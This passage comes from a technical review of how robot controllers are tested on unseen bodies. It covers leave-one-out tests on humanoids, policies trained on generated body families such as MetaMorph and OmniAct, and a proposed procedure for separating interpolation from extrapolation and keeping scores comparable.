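A program can generate thousands of leg lengths, but only a limited number of humanoid designs exist. Setting several aside for testing would leave few for training, and the result could depend heavily on which ones the researcher picked. Leave-one-out testing avoids this choice by holding out every body in turn. With n bodies, a researcher trains n controllers, each on all the bodies except one, and tests each controller on the body it missed. The overall score is

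(1/n) · Σ J(c₋ᵢ, mᵢ), summed over every body i,

where c₋ᵢ is the controller trained without body mᵢ. The n results are not independent. With seven bodies, any two controllers have five of their six training bodies in common.

### Seven robots that have to get up

In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) used this method on simulated versions of seven small humanoids from RoboCup, a robot football competition. They are 0.48 to 0.81 metres tall and weigh roughly 3 to 8 kg. Each trial started with the robot lying in a random position and lasted up to ten seconds. The robot succeeded if it stood up and stayed up until the end.

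The policy bends the shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles, and moves the left and right sides together, so the same five commands work on all seven robots. It receives no description of the body and has almost no memory, so it can detect a heavier robot only from clues such as joints that lag behind their targets.

For each held-out robot, Spraggett trained ten policies from different random starts and tested each policy 100 times on every robot. When held out, Wolfgang got up 72 per cent of the time, but the other six robots each got up only 17 to 42 per cent of the time. The average over all seven is therefore between 28 and 43 per cent.

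### How to read the heat map

Spraggett presents the results as a seven-by-seven grid of coloured cells. Each row is a robot left out of training, and each column is a robot used for testing. The cells on the diagonal show the zero-shot results, where the test robot is the one left out. The other 42 cells show scores on robots included in training.

Of those 42 scores, 21 were above 80 per cent, which Spraggett describes as strong robustness. These high scores are evidence that a policy can still work when one robot is removed from its training set, but not that it can control a new robot. The other 21 scores were 80 per cent or lower, so some of the poor zero-shot results may come from policies that had not fully learned the task on any robot.

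The fairest comparisons are within a column, because the test robot stays the same and only the training set changes. The two smallest robots did worse when training left out robots of similar size, and much better when it left out the tallest ones. Every training set had six robots and the same number of training steps, so extra training does not explain the improvement. Training on tall robots seems to have led the policy to learn movements that did not suit small ones.

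### The specialist as an upper reference

Wolfgang's 72 per cent success rate at getting up is hard to interpret without a reference, which is usually the success rate of a specialist trained on the test robot itself. Spraggett compared specialists with the best policy trained on six robots, which succeeded more than 58 per cent of the time on each of the seven. The robot left out of its training must have been Wolfgang, since success rates on the other unseen robots never exceeded 42 per cent. On Wolfgang, this policy's success rate was 20 percentage points below the specialist's, so the specialist succeeded about 92 per cent of the time.

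However, a specialist's success rate is not a strict upper limit. On NUGUS, the tallest robot, the shared policy succeeded 81 per cent of the time and the specialist about 20 per cent. The specialist evidently failed to find a way of standing up that NUGUS was capable of.

The specialist's score is also a valid reference only if the specialist trained on the exact body used in the test. In *MimicAll*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 4,096 humanoid bodies and a specialist on the standard Unitree G1, then tested both on 24 altered G1s. The shared policy completed 99.4 per cent of one set of movements and the specialist 42.9 per cent. The shared policy had trained on eight of the 24 altered bodies, and the specialist on none. The specialist's low score therefore reflects its training on a single body, not the best performance possible on the altered ones.

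### Outliers and the choice of training robots

Spraggett also varied the number of training robots while holding out Wolfgang. Training on a single robot, the OP3, gave a success rate of 37 per cent. Training on four raised it to 86 per cent, the figure in the paper's abstract. With all six, it was 72 per cent, and the standard deviation between runs was 21 points, compared with 7 for four robots.

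Spraggett attributes the decline to two outliers, NUGUS and Bez3, which may need different ways of getting up. Bez3 is unusually light for its height, 8 cm taller than the similar Bez2 but about 0.7 kg lighter. Training time per robot may also have mattered. If every policy trained for the same 600,000 steps, each robot got about 150,000 steps in a set of four and 100,000 in a set of six.

The 86 per cent figure is a poor estimate of performance on a new robot. Spraggett chose Wolfgang for this test because it had the best zero-shot result, and the figure comes from the most successful of several training sets. When the held-out robot was Sigmaban, the heaviest of the seven, the success rate never rose much above 46 per cent.

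A policy trained on three very different robots (Bez1, Bez3 and NUGUS) succeeded in at most 16 per cent of trials on either held-out robot. Spraggett concludes that training robots need to cover the range of bodies without large gaps. But NUGUS was so hard to learn alone that the policy may also have failed on its training robots. Its success rate on those three would help to separate the two explanations.

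Similarity in height and weight does not reliably predict which robots help each other. NUGUS is the closest to Wolfgang in both, but Wolfgang's best result came from a set without NUGUS, in which every robot was at least 10 cm shorter than Wolfgang.

### Twelve robots and one template

Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) had much better results with XHugWBC, a walking policy presented in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained it on random variations of one robot, the G1, and tested it on 12 humanoids weighing 18 to 66 kg.

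Randomly changing a robot's physical properties can easily produce a body that could not exist. A solid part has three principal moments of inertia, which measure how hard it is to spin about each of three axes, and any two of them must add up to more than the third. Changing valid moments of 2, 2 and 3 by 30 per cent each could give 1.4, 1.4 and 3.9, which break this rule.

To avoid this, Xue and colleagues stretch, shear and shift each part, change its density, and calculate the resulting mass and inertia:

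J′ = UJUᵀ

The new part's matrix is J′ = UJUᵀ, where J is a 4 × 4 matrix that combines the original part's mass, centre of mass and inertia, and U is an invertible matrix built from ten random numbers. A part is physically possible if vᵀJv is positive for every non-zero vector v. If the original part meets this condition, the new one does too, because vᵀJ′v = (Uᵀv)ᵀJ(Uᵀv). When trained instead on bodies with simple box-shaped parts, the same network worked on only a few of the test robots.

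A single policy network controls different robots through 32 numbered joint slots. Each joint, such as the left knee, always has the same slot. Slots for joints that a robot lacks are set to zero, and a separate signal marks which joints the policy can control. During training, joints in the waist, arms and head were randomly locked, leaving 12 to 32 working joints, and the order of the three hip axes was shuffled. The policy receives a map of how the joints connect, but not the masses or lengths of the robot's parts.

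All 12 robots survived every simulated trial, although a trial ended only if the torso tilted by more than 80 degrees. The specialists also survived every trial, so errors in following commands are more informative than survival. The table gives the average error in forward speed, in centimetres per second.

| Robot | Mass | XHugWBC, zero-shot | Specialist | XHugWBC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
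| Booster K1 | 18 kg | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| Booster T1 | 31 kg | 9.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Unitree G1 | 33 kg | 4.7 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Fourier N1 | 39 kg | 9.0 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Agibot X2 | 40 kg | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| EngineAI PM01 | 40 kg | 7.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| TianGong-1 | 42 kg | 12.1 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| LeJu Kuavo | 52 kg | 7.5 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Dobot Atom | 60 kg | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| TianGong-2 | 61 kg | 9.4 | 6.7 | 7.9 |
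| MagicLab Gen1 | 66 kg | 10.6 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Unitree H1-2 | 66 kg | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

XHugWBC had its smallest error on the G1. This is unsurprising compared with the other results, because every training body was a variation of the G1, although Xue and colleagues count the G1 among the 12 unseen robots. The largest error was on the Booster K1, which was outside the training range because it is lighter than any randomised G1 could be. With every part at its lightest setting, a G1 would still weigh about 21 kg.

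On the Kuavo, XHugWBC followed speed commands slightly better than the specialist but missed the commanded body height by 12.6 cm, compared with 4.2 cm for the specialist. On total reward, it reached about 85 per cent of the specialists' scores. After further training on each robot, it beat them by about 10 per cent, another sign that the specialists' scores are not an upper limit.

Xue and colleagues also ran the policy without fine-tuning on seven physical robots, two of which were versions of the G1. All seven completed their tasks. In a simpler test, the researchers commanded each robot to walk at 60 cm/s for ten seconds and repeated this five times. The average error was 6.2 to 6.5 cm/s on the two G1s, up from about 5 in simulation. It rose from 6.3 to 13.1 on the Dobot Atom and from 6.5 to 11.7 on the H1-2, which the researchers attribute to larger gear reductions and looser joints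 in these full-size robots. Randomising limb shapes would not cover these differences between simulation and reality.

### Before and after brief fine-tuning

Once a policy trains on a new robot, even briefly, that robot is no longer held out. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) recommends that evaluations distinguish robots with no data from robots with some. *H-Zero* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a walking policy in both situations.

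They measured zero-shot performance by how long a robot kept going, as a percentage of the time limit. The table shows how four unseen robots performed as the training set grew. The A1 and Go2 are four-legged robots that had to walk upright on their hind legs.

| Training robots | H1-2 | Booster T1 | PND Adam | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 99 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| H1, N1 | 99 | 99 | 12 | 12 |
| H1, N1, G1 | 87 | 48 | 85 | 15 |
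| H1, N1, G1, A1 | 100 | 99 | 17 | 99 |

Training on the H1 alone worked for its successor, the H1-2, but for almost no other robot. Similarly, the Go2 barely moved until its close relative, the A1, was added to the training set. Results for the T1 and Adam were less predictable, since adding a robot to the training set sometimes made them much worse. Lin and colleagues do not report variation between training runs, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

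Lin and colleagues report that adding the A1 to the training set raised the average over all unseen robots from 58 to 81 per cent, although their figures for individual robots average 78. Almost all of the increase came from the other four-legged robots. The eight unseen humanoids averaged 75 per cent before and 76 per cent after. The more diverse training set therefore helped with robots like the A1, but not with humanoids in general.

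Staying upright is also easier than walking well. The next table compares total rewards before and after fine-tuning with those of a specialist trained from scratch for 50,000 rounds.

| Robot | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| PND Adam | 20 | 52 (2,000 rounds) | 52 |
| Booster T1 | 37 | 52 (2,000 rounds) | 49 |
| Unitree H1-2 | 31 | 53 (5,000 rounds) | 51 |
| Unitree Aliengo | 53 | 53 (500 rounds) | 53 |

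The H1-2 lasted at least 87 per cent of the time limit with every mix of training robots, but its zero-shot reward was only about 60 per cent of the specialist's. Its error in forward speed was 17 cm/s, three times the specialist's. Fine-tuning closed the gap in at most a tenth of the specialist's training time. But the original policy had already trained for 50,000 rounds, so the saving depends on reusing that policy for several robots.

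The physical robots followed the same pattern. Without fine-tuning they could walk, but they were jittery and drifted off course. Brief fine-tuning made them steadier.

### Why the results differ so much

The task accounts for part of the difference between 17 per cent and 100 per cent. A walking robot starts upright and touches the ground only with its feet, while a fallen one may have to push off with its arms or knees, so its limb proportions matter more. Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in MimicAll by testing the same policy on the same training bodies with two sets of new movements. The policy completed 97 per cent of a set based on walking styles, but only 67 per cent of a more varied set that included getting up from the ground.

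The spread of training bodies matters as well as their number. MimicAll's 4,096 bodies were all variations of 16 humanoid designs. On the more varied movements, different versions of the policy succeeded 52 to 68 per cent of the time on those designs, including altered bodies outside the training range. On five new designs, no version succeeded more than 8.2 per cent of the time. XHugWBC started from only one design but also varied that design's joint layout, which may have helped it cope with other designs. But it used a different network and an easier task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of layout.

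Giving a policy information about the robot's body can improve or worsen its performance. H-Zero's average fell from 54 to 41 per cent when its policy received each robot's physical measurements. With only three training robots, those measurements formed three separate clusters, so the policy could have used them just to identify the robot. In MimicAll's walking-style test, a full description of the body raised success on altered versions of known designs from 87 to 92 per cent, but lowered it on new designs from 10–13 to 3–6 per cent. Networks designed to process such descriptions may use them better, but a description seems most useful when training included similar bodies.

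The remaining factor is how closely the held-out robot resembles the most similar robot in training. *McARL* (2025) measures the distance between four-legged robots by comparing 14 properties, each scaled by how much it normally varies, and reports that performance falls as this distance grows. In *CrossBFM*, Do, Phuong and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation for the results of a leave-one-out test on three humanoids. They trained an encoder on two of the robots and tested it on the third. The encoder is a network that translates a robot's movements into a code shared by all the robots, and a separate controller for each robot turns that code into motor commands. The third robot's controller had already been trained on that robot, so the test measured only how well the encoder generalised.

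A score of zero meant that the encoder's code was no better than a random one, and 100 per cent meant that it worked as well as the code from an encoder trained on all three robots. The M3 scored 89 per cent, the N1 56 per cent and the T1 13 per cent. Do and colleagues point out that the M3 and N1 are similar, while the T1 is smaller and differently built. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because it applies equally to the M3 and the N1, yet their scores differ by 33 points.

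How close two robots are may also depend on the task. In the H-Zero experiments, adding the N1 to the training set raised the T1's result from 7 to 99 per cent of the time limit. Do and colleagues also included the N1 in training when they held out the T1, but it made little difference.

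## Controllers trained on large families of generated bodies

With only seven or twelve robots available, one unusual design can change the result of a test. Programs that generate bodies remove this limit on numbers, and researchers have used them to train single controllers on 100, 800 and several hundred thousand bodies. The test bodies usually come from the same program as the training bodies, so they are plentiful, but success on them is weaker evidence that a controller will work on other kinds of bodies.

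### One network for any number of limbs

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a network built for the Ant's eight joints can't control a robot with twelve. *MetaMorph* (Gupta, Fan and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by treating a body as a list of limbs.

1. Start at the root of the body and list its limbs, following each branch to its end before starting the next.
2. For each limb, combine its current readings, such as position, speed and joint angle, with its fixed properties, such as length, density and joint range. The result is called a token.
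3. Pass every token through the same weights to get a vector of standard length, then add a learned vector for its place in the list.
4. Let the limbs exchange information through a transformer's attention layers.
5. Use one shared set of output weights to turn each limb's final vector into commands for its joints.

A robot with six limbs has six tokens and a robot with ten has ten, but the weights are the same. In each attention layer, the new vector for limb i is a weighted sum of vectors from all the limbs. The weight on limb j is

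exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ik), summed over every limb k, where s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d.

The network calculates a vector q_i from limb i and a vector k_j from limb j, both of length d. If one limb has a score s of 2 and another has 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A knee's command can therefore depend heavily on the opposite foot and hardly at all on an arm.

Without the fixed properties, the same transformer failed to learn to control the 100 training robots. A description of the robot made H-Zero's policy worse on new robots, but H-Zero was trained on only three bodies. It is harder for a network to use the description merely to identify each body when there are 100.

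### The UNIMAL test bodies

Gupta and colleagues took their robots from UNIMAL, a design space of more than 10¹⁸ possible robots. Each has a spherical head and cylindrical limbs, with up to two motorised hinges at each connection. The 100 training bodies came from 300 that had evolved to perform well in three environments, so they are not a random sample of the design space.

For the main zero-shot test, the researchers made four random variants of each of the 100 training bodies for each of six properties: limb density, limb shape, joint range, joint damping, motor gearing and armature (the inertia of a motor's moving parts). This gave 2,400 test bodies, 400 per property, but only 100 different arrangements of limbs, all of which the controller had trained on.

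MetaMorph outperformed both a network that passed messages between neighbouring limbs and the transformer without body descriptions, whichever body property was changed. It did worst when joint ranges changed, which can require a different gait.

The tests of damping and armature went beyond interpolation, because all the training bodies had the same values for both. MetaMorph performed well despite these changes, which surprised Gupta and colleagues. However, a controller may tolerate a modest change in damping without adjusting to it, just as a static network can tolerate a slightly shorter leg.

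Gupta and colleagues also tested the controller on 100 UNIMAL robots with new arrangements of limbs. It performed well without further training, and fine-tuning it took a third to half as long as training from scratch. This is a harder test than changing the limbs of a robot used in training, although the new robots still had the same kinds of parts.

### Graphs instead of lists

Similar bodies can look different when they are represented as lists of limbs. In an example from *GCNT* (Luo, Yao and Xiao, 2025), a robot's thighs are second and fourth in the list, but its mirror image's thighs are third and fifth. A network that relies on list position might not treat them as the same parts.

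GCNT represents the body as a graph, in which limbs are nodes and joints are the links between them. A graph convolution mixes each limb's features with those of its neighbours. To summarise the whole body, GCNT gives each limb a label for its type, repeatedly replaces that label with one that also reflects its neighbours' labels, and counts how often each label occurs. It also adds a learned term to the attention score:

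s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d + R(D_ij),

where D_ij is the number of links between the two limbs. If two limbs match equally well but R is 0 for the nearer one and −1 for the other, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

Luo and colleagues tested GCNT on seven unseen bodies from a separate set of simple walkers, humanoids and cheetah-like runners. They compared it with SMP, which passes messages from limb to limb; AMORPHEUS, a plain transformer; and SWAT, a transformer that receives information about the body's structure. The table gives average rewards over three training runs.

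| Unseen body | GCNT | SWAT | AMORPHEUS | SMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 3 limbs | 171 | 417 | 651 | 142 |
| Walker, 6 limbs | 2,933 | 935 | 1,463 | 1,424 |
| Humanoid, no left leg | 3,509 | 2,464 | 883 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid, no right knee | 3,332 | 958 | 1,598 | 304 |
| Cheetah, 3 limbs | 96 | −157 | 87 | 211 |
| Cheetah, 5 limbs | 2,440 | 986 | 2,245 | 2,149 |
| Cheetah, 6 limbs | 4,780 | 3,252 | 4,322 | 4,726 |

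GCNT came first on five of the seven, but its lead on the six-limbed cheetah was only about 1 per cent. It did badly on both three-limbed bodies. The three-limbed walker was within the training range, since the training walkers had two, four, five or seven limbs, but GCNT scored only 171 on it. Interpolation is evidently not always easy when removing a limb changes how a body has to move.

The humanoid results are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look. Training included a humanoid with no right leg and another with no left knee, so both test humanoids, like the injured Ants, appear to be mirror images of training bodies. If GCNT's limb types do not distinguish left from right, it summarises each test body and the training body it mirrors identically.

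On UNIMAL, Luo and colleagues repeated the tests with altered limbs and joints, and GCNT generalised better than MetaMorph. They published that comparison only as a chart. The limb arrangements were again those used in training.

### Passing information along the body

Attention compares every pair of limbs, so its cost rises quickly with the size of the body. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RecMorph*, replaced it with a recurrent network that moves along the list of limbs:

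h_j = tanh(A·h_(j−1) + B·u_j + b)

Here u_j holds the features of limb j, h_j is the information carried forward from it, and A, B and b are the same for every limb. A second pass runs in the opposite direction. With 30 limbs, attention makes 900 comparisons in each layer, while the two passes take 60 steps. The network clears h at every control step, so it carries information between limbs but stores nothing about earlier movements.

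RecMorph had the highest average training score on all five UNIMAL tasks, 5 to 48 per cent above the best earlier method. These margins are somewhat generous, because Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of recurrent unit and used the best one for each task. They also report better zero-shot results than MetaMorph and other earlier methods on altered limbs, altered joints and new arrangements, but again show these results only in a chart.

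A controller can overfit to the description of a body as well as to the body itself. Rao and colleagues changed the order of sibling branches in the list describing the robot, without changing the robot. In two training runs, average scores fell from 1,095 to 399 and from 1,065 to 414. When they also varied the order during training, the losses shrank to between 4 and 7 per cent.

*RecMorph*'s abstract mentions generalising to bodies with up to 30 limbs, compared with 12 in the original benchmark. But the researchers trained a new controller on those larger bodies, so the experiment is evidence that the method can learn to control them. It does not test whether a controller trained on bodies with up to 12 limbs can control bodies with 30.

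The tests on commercial four-legged robots did not hold out any bodies either. A single RecMorph controller was trained on the Unitree Go1 and Go2 and two versions of ANYmal. In simulation, its average speed error across all four was 0.16 m/s, compared with 0.28 m/s for specialists. On a slippery floor, its fall rate was 77 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the specialists. ModuMorph, an earlier network that generates some of its weights from the body description, did better than RecMorph on all four measures on the slippery floor. GCNT fell almost every time even with normal friction.

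A separately trained RecMorph controller completed 40 trials of 15 seconds on the physical Go1 and Go2 without falling. In 20 of these trials, the Go2 had masked feet or a foot wrapped in plastic, which is a small test of robustness to an altered body.

### How many training bodies are enough?

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* measures how performance on unseen robots changes as the number of training robots grows. The researchers generated a set of 1,012 robots, GenBot-1K, with 348 humanoids, 332 four-legged robots and 332 six-legged ones. They randomly held out 204 and trained on 5 to 100 per cent of the remaining 808.

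They first trained a PPO specialist for every robot, which took about five days on 160 graphics cards, and then trained one network to imitate the specialists. This network combines the readings from all the joints, weighting each joint's readings based on its description, and uses the description again to calculate that joint's command.

| Training and test robots | Largest training set | Result on unseen robots |
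|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 265 | levelled off at about 100 |
| Six-legged | 265 | levelled off at about 100 |
| Humanoid | 278 | still improving |
| All three together | 808 | reward rose from 18 to nearly 30 |

More robots also meant more training data, so a control experiment kept the number of robots at 5 per cent and increased the data from each one. Quadrupling the data improved performance, but adding more made little difference. This is good evidence that the variety of bodies mattered, which Triebold and Yaman's comparison of larger and wider grids could not establish.

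The curve probably levels off at 100 robots because the generator varied them so little. It chose each thigh length from five values, each overall size from three and the number of knee joints per leg from four. A hundred robots are enough to include each value many times. Mass distribution, joint damping and motor type did not vary within a class, so the curve could level off without the controller having learned to handle changes in any of them.

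Policies trained on one class and tested on all three earned average rewards between a half and a fifth of the best combined policy's. About a third of the test robots belonged to the class each policy had trained on. If rewards were similar across classes, a policy that matched the combined policy on its own class and earned nothing on the others would score about a third as much. Rewards differed somewhat between classes, but the result suggests that little ability transferred from one class to another.

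### Hundreds of thousands of robot arms

*OmniAct* applies the same approach to arms that pick up objects, move them, and open or close things. The final dataset has about 1.03 million successful demonstrations from 800,196 arms, although the paper's title refers to one million manipulators. The generator varied the number and type of joints, the lengths and masses of the links, the grippers, and the stiffness of the motors. Only about one candidate in 250 passed the checks for self-collision and ability to reach an object.

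The network receives camera images, a written instruction and a token for each joint and fingertip. Each token gives the part's position and direction of movement from the camera's viewpoint, so the network can relate the arm to the objects in the picture. As in GCNT, the number of links between two parts affects the attention between them.

The researchers reserved 5 per cent of arms and 5 per cent of scenes, and tested on 2,000 episodes in which neither the arm nor the scene had appeared in training. OmniAct succeeded in 63.0 per cent. The runner-up, with 57.9 per cent, was a version of UMI, a method that does not use a description of the arm. It had the same camera views and had trained on the same demonstrations, so the 5.1-point gap mainly measures what the description adds. Removing the description from OmniAct also lowered its success rate by 5.1 points. The best policy trained on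 existing robots reached 17.8 per cent, so most of OmniAct's advantage over such policies seems to come from its training data.

With equal steps, OmniAct scores 64.7 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 41.1 per cent. The gap is about four standard errors, though GPT-6 Astra's standard error of 5.8 points implies a sample of only about 70 episodes. When GPT-6 Astra has twice as many steps, it trails by less than two standard errors, so the two might then be nearly equal.

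OmniAct's success rate was still rising at this scale. It was 36.2 per cent after training on about 100,000 arms, 56.5 per cent with 400,000 and 63.0 per cent with the full set. Each doubling added about ten points at first and 6.5 at the end. However, most arms had only one or two demonstrations, so the smaller sets also had far fewer demonstrations. Without a control like the one for GenBot-1K, we can't tell how much of the gain came from having more bodies.

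By contrast, about 100 bodies were enough for the four-legged robots. The number needed evidently depends on the task and on how much the generated bodies vary, so neither figure is a general rule.

### What a shared generator can hide

Suppose a generator draws both training and test bodies at random from a distribution P. The average test score then estimates

E[J(c, m)], with m drawn from P,

which is also what the training score estimates as the number of training bodies grows. The generalisation gap can therefore shrink to almost nothing even if the controller fails on every body that P cannot produce.

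With few training bodies, some test bodies will still fall outside the training range by chance. If a generator draws 30 independent measurements from continuous ranges, a new body has about a 45 per cent chance of falling outside the range of 100 training bodies on at least one measurement, though usually by very little. With 800,000 training bodies, the chance is below 0.01 per cent. A larger training set therefore makes the test more purely one of interpolation, though the test is not trivial, because the test bodies may still combine measurements in new ways.

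OmniAct's test episodes also include only tasks known to be possible, because each comes from a demonstration in which a planner had already completed the task with that arm. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a real robot may be given a task that its arm cannot complete.

Few of the studies include bodies that avoid these problems.

| Controller | Bodies from outside the generator | More limbs than in training | Physical robots |
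|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMorph | none | no | none |
| GCNT | none | no | none |
| RecMorph | none held out | no | Go1 and Go2, both used in training |
| GenBot-1K policy | Go2 and H1 | six-legged robots, for policies trained only on four-legged ones | Go2 and H1, both unseen |
| OmniAct | Franka and OpenYAM | no | Franka and OpenYAM, both unseen |

The Go2 and H1 are less independent of GenBot-1K than the table suggests, because the researchers partly based the generator's standard dimensions on them. They excluded the standard designs from training, and the closest training humanoid differed from the H1 by about 10 cm in height. Under the policy, the Go2 walked steadily over grass, gravel and cobblestones, and the H1 walked less well. The Go2 also walked, with a limp, when the researchers restricted one knee to a fifth of its normal range, but the generator produces robots with that restriction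 too. These trials are useful tests of transfer from simulation to reality, but weak evidence about unfamiliar designs.

OmniAct provides a better comparison because its two physical arms differ greatly in how closely they resemble the training arms. The Franka is similar to many of them. The OpenYAM has a shorter reach than almost 99 per cent of them, is unusually far from its nearest neighbour in the dataset, and was tested with a gripper that did not appear in training. Each method had 20 attempts per arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere.

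| Method | Unseen simulated arms | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 63.0% | 14/20 | 13/20 |
| UMI, same data and cameras | 57.9% | 11/20 | 0/20 |
| MolmoAct2, trained for each arm | up to 14.7% | 14/20 | 7/20 |

OmniAct and UMI performed similarly on the simulated arms and on the Franka, but on the OpenYAM OmniAct succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and UMI in none. The description of the body had looked like a minor improvement on a benchmark drawn from the training generator, but it may have been essential on an unusual arm. Twenty attempts are enough to distinguish OmniAct from UMI on the OpenYAM, but not to be sure that OmniAct is better than MolmoAct2 there, since two equally good methods would differ by at least the observed gap about 11 per cent of the time.

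In a larger simulated test on the Franka arm, OmniAct had the highest overall success rate, 69.1 per cent, against 63.0 per cent for the next best policy, which had trained on that arm. But on closing tasks it succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time, compared with 76.3 per cent for the specialised policy MolmoAct2.

Even the OpenYAM is within the training range, though at its edge. Its reach, mass and motor stiffness are all low, but the generator produced some arms with lower values of each. Only the gripper was entirely new, and the researchers did not measure its effect by also testing the arm with a familiar one.

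## How to design a test on unseen bodies

A shared generator can make a controller look more general than it is, but the choice of test bodies, the score and the selection of training runs matter just as much. A researcher can settle all of these before training starts.

### Separating interpolation from extrapolation

In 2018, Packer and colleagues complained that each study of generalisation used its own environments, variations and procedure. Their common protocol has three versions of each task, called default (D), random (R) and extreme (E). For the one-legged hopper, torso density is 1,000 in D, 750 to 1,250 in R, and either 500 to 750 or 1,250 to 1,500 in E.

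They trained on each version and tested on all three. If RE is the success rate after training on R and testing on E, and the other pairs follow the same pattern, their main measures are

interpolation = RR

extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3).

The second formula is a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Success rates of 80, 60 and 10 per cent have an ordinary average of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of 36. A single rate of zero makes the score zero.

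In E, all settings are extreme at once, so you can't tell from a failure which change caused it. The extreme intervals are also fairly narrow and begin where the random ones end, so the protocol can't distinguish a controller that fails just outside its training range from one that fails only much further out.

Kirk and colleagues reviewed 55 environments for testing generalisation. Only 19 varied the dynamics (how the agent or its surroundings respond to an action), and only one of those varied the dynamics alone. Many environments generated their variations from a random seed, so the researcher could choose only how many seeds to use for training. Kirk and colleagues recommend letting a generator supply variety while the researcher controls the factors of interest.

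They also rank the kinds of test by difficulty. Interpolation on a numerical scale is probably the easiest, followed by new combinations of familiar categories, then extrapolation on a scale. New categories are the hardest. By that ranking, if every training body had all its legs, removing a leg is a harder test than slightly shortening one.

The more recent *Intelligence Across Embodiments* distinguishes a robot with no training data from a new pairing of task and robot, where the policy has already practised other tasks on that robot. It also recommends recording how much the behaviour has to change. For example, one new robot may be able to unfold a garment by shaking it, a strategy the policy has already learned, while a slower new robot needs a different strategy and has to unfold it in stages.

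### The procedure

A researcher can combine these ideas as follows.

1. Name the factor that will be new in the test, such as leg length, mass, damage, number of limbs or the whole robot. Keep the other factors in the same ranges for training and testing.
2. Set the training range and three test zones: inside the range, just beyond it and far beyond it.
3. Generate the bodies, divide them into training, validation and test sets, and save the list. Check the test set for near-duplicates and mirror images of training bodies.
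4. Choose one evaluation score, one threshold for success and one main comparison.
5. Train every method and control several times, with the same effort spent on tuning each.
6. Use only the validation bodies to choose settings, decide when to stop training and pick the final controllers.
7. Score those controllers on the test bodies once, and report every run.

The table gives possible zones for the Ant, whose standard lower leg is 0.40 units long. The training ranges for length and mass each have a gap, and the test bodies inside the range come from these gaps so that they are new to the agent.

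| Factor | Training | Inside the range | Just beyond | Far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-leg length | 0.35–0.42 and 0.45–0.48 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.31–0.34 or 0.49–0.52 | 0.20 or 0.60 |
| Torso mass, % of standard | 80–105 and 115–130 | 106–114 | 70–79 or 131–140 | 50 or 200 |
| Damage | none, or one joint locked | one joint limited to half its range | two joints locked | one leg missing |
| Number of legs | 4 and 8 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

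Whole robots can't be placed on a scale like this. A researcher with only a few robots can leave out each one in turn for testing, as in the tests on humanoids, but must then choose the validation robot from those that remain. With seven robots, that leaves five for training, one for validation and one for testing.

Selecting controllers on validation bodies inside the training range favours those that interpolate well. Placing some validation bodies just beyond the range may help to find controllers that extrapolate, but the test bodies should then lie further out. Packer and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings by its success on the version of the environment it had trained on, so extrapolation scores did not influence the choice.

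Test robots can influence an experiment even if no controller trains on them. In *MorFiC*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on random variations of the four-legged Unitree Go2 and tested it on other robots. They describe the training ranges as moderate variation around the Go2. However, each end of the ranges for thigh, calf, hip and trunk mass equals the value for the Go2 or for one of three test robots, the Go1, A1 and Mini Cheetah. The test robots' measurements therefore appear to have helped set the ranges. All three robots lie within the training ranges for these masses or at their edges, so they are a milder test than a reader might expect from three different robots.

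Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If a researcher changes the method after seeing the test scores and then tests again on the same bodies, those bodies have become validation bodies. Reserving a second test set at the start allows one more test on bodies that have not influenced the method.

### Keeping the score the same for every body

A change in the reward can look like a failure to generalise. *Multi-Loco* (2025) describes a policy that earned an average return of 388 on the four-legged A1 and 296 on the Go2, which it had not trained on. The return was about a quarter lower on the Go2, but trial length, speed tracking and a measure of motor variation differed by about 5 per cent or less between the two robots. The paper attributes the drop in return mainly to a different target height in the reward.

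The difference in scores can be much larger. In the simulator used for *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion*, the robot Spot collects about 350 points per trial and ANYmal-D about 25, because each has its own reward formula. A policy that walked equally well on both robots would score only about 7 per cent as much on ANYmal-D as on Spot.

Policies trained with different rewards can still be compared if they are all evaluated with the same score. Oh and colleagues, for example, used the same evaluation reward for both policies they compared.

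The same reward formula can give different scores to bodies that perform equally well. Packer and colleagues point out that a heavier torso changes how much energy a robot uses, and therefore its reward, even if it walks just as far, so they measured success rates instead.

A test that reports only survival or only speed can be misleading. When Mishra and colleagues commanded the B1, a much heavier robot than any in training, to move at 2 m/s, every simulated copy survived but the average speed was about 0.2 m/s, which they counted as a failure. On the Go1, the controller with the higher speed had the lower survival rate. Ordinary PPO reached 1.93 m/s with 91 per cent survival, while the MorFiC policy reached 2.06 m/s with 55 per cent, so ranking them by speed alone would put the less reliable controller first.

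When scores have to be comparable across very different bodies, each can be placed on a scale between a useless controller and a good one. Do and colleagues did this in their leave-one-out test on humanoids. Applied to a controller c on body m, the formula is

normalised score = (J(c, m) − J(floor, m)) / (J(specialist, m) − J(floor, m)).

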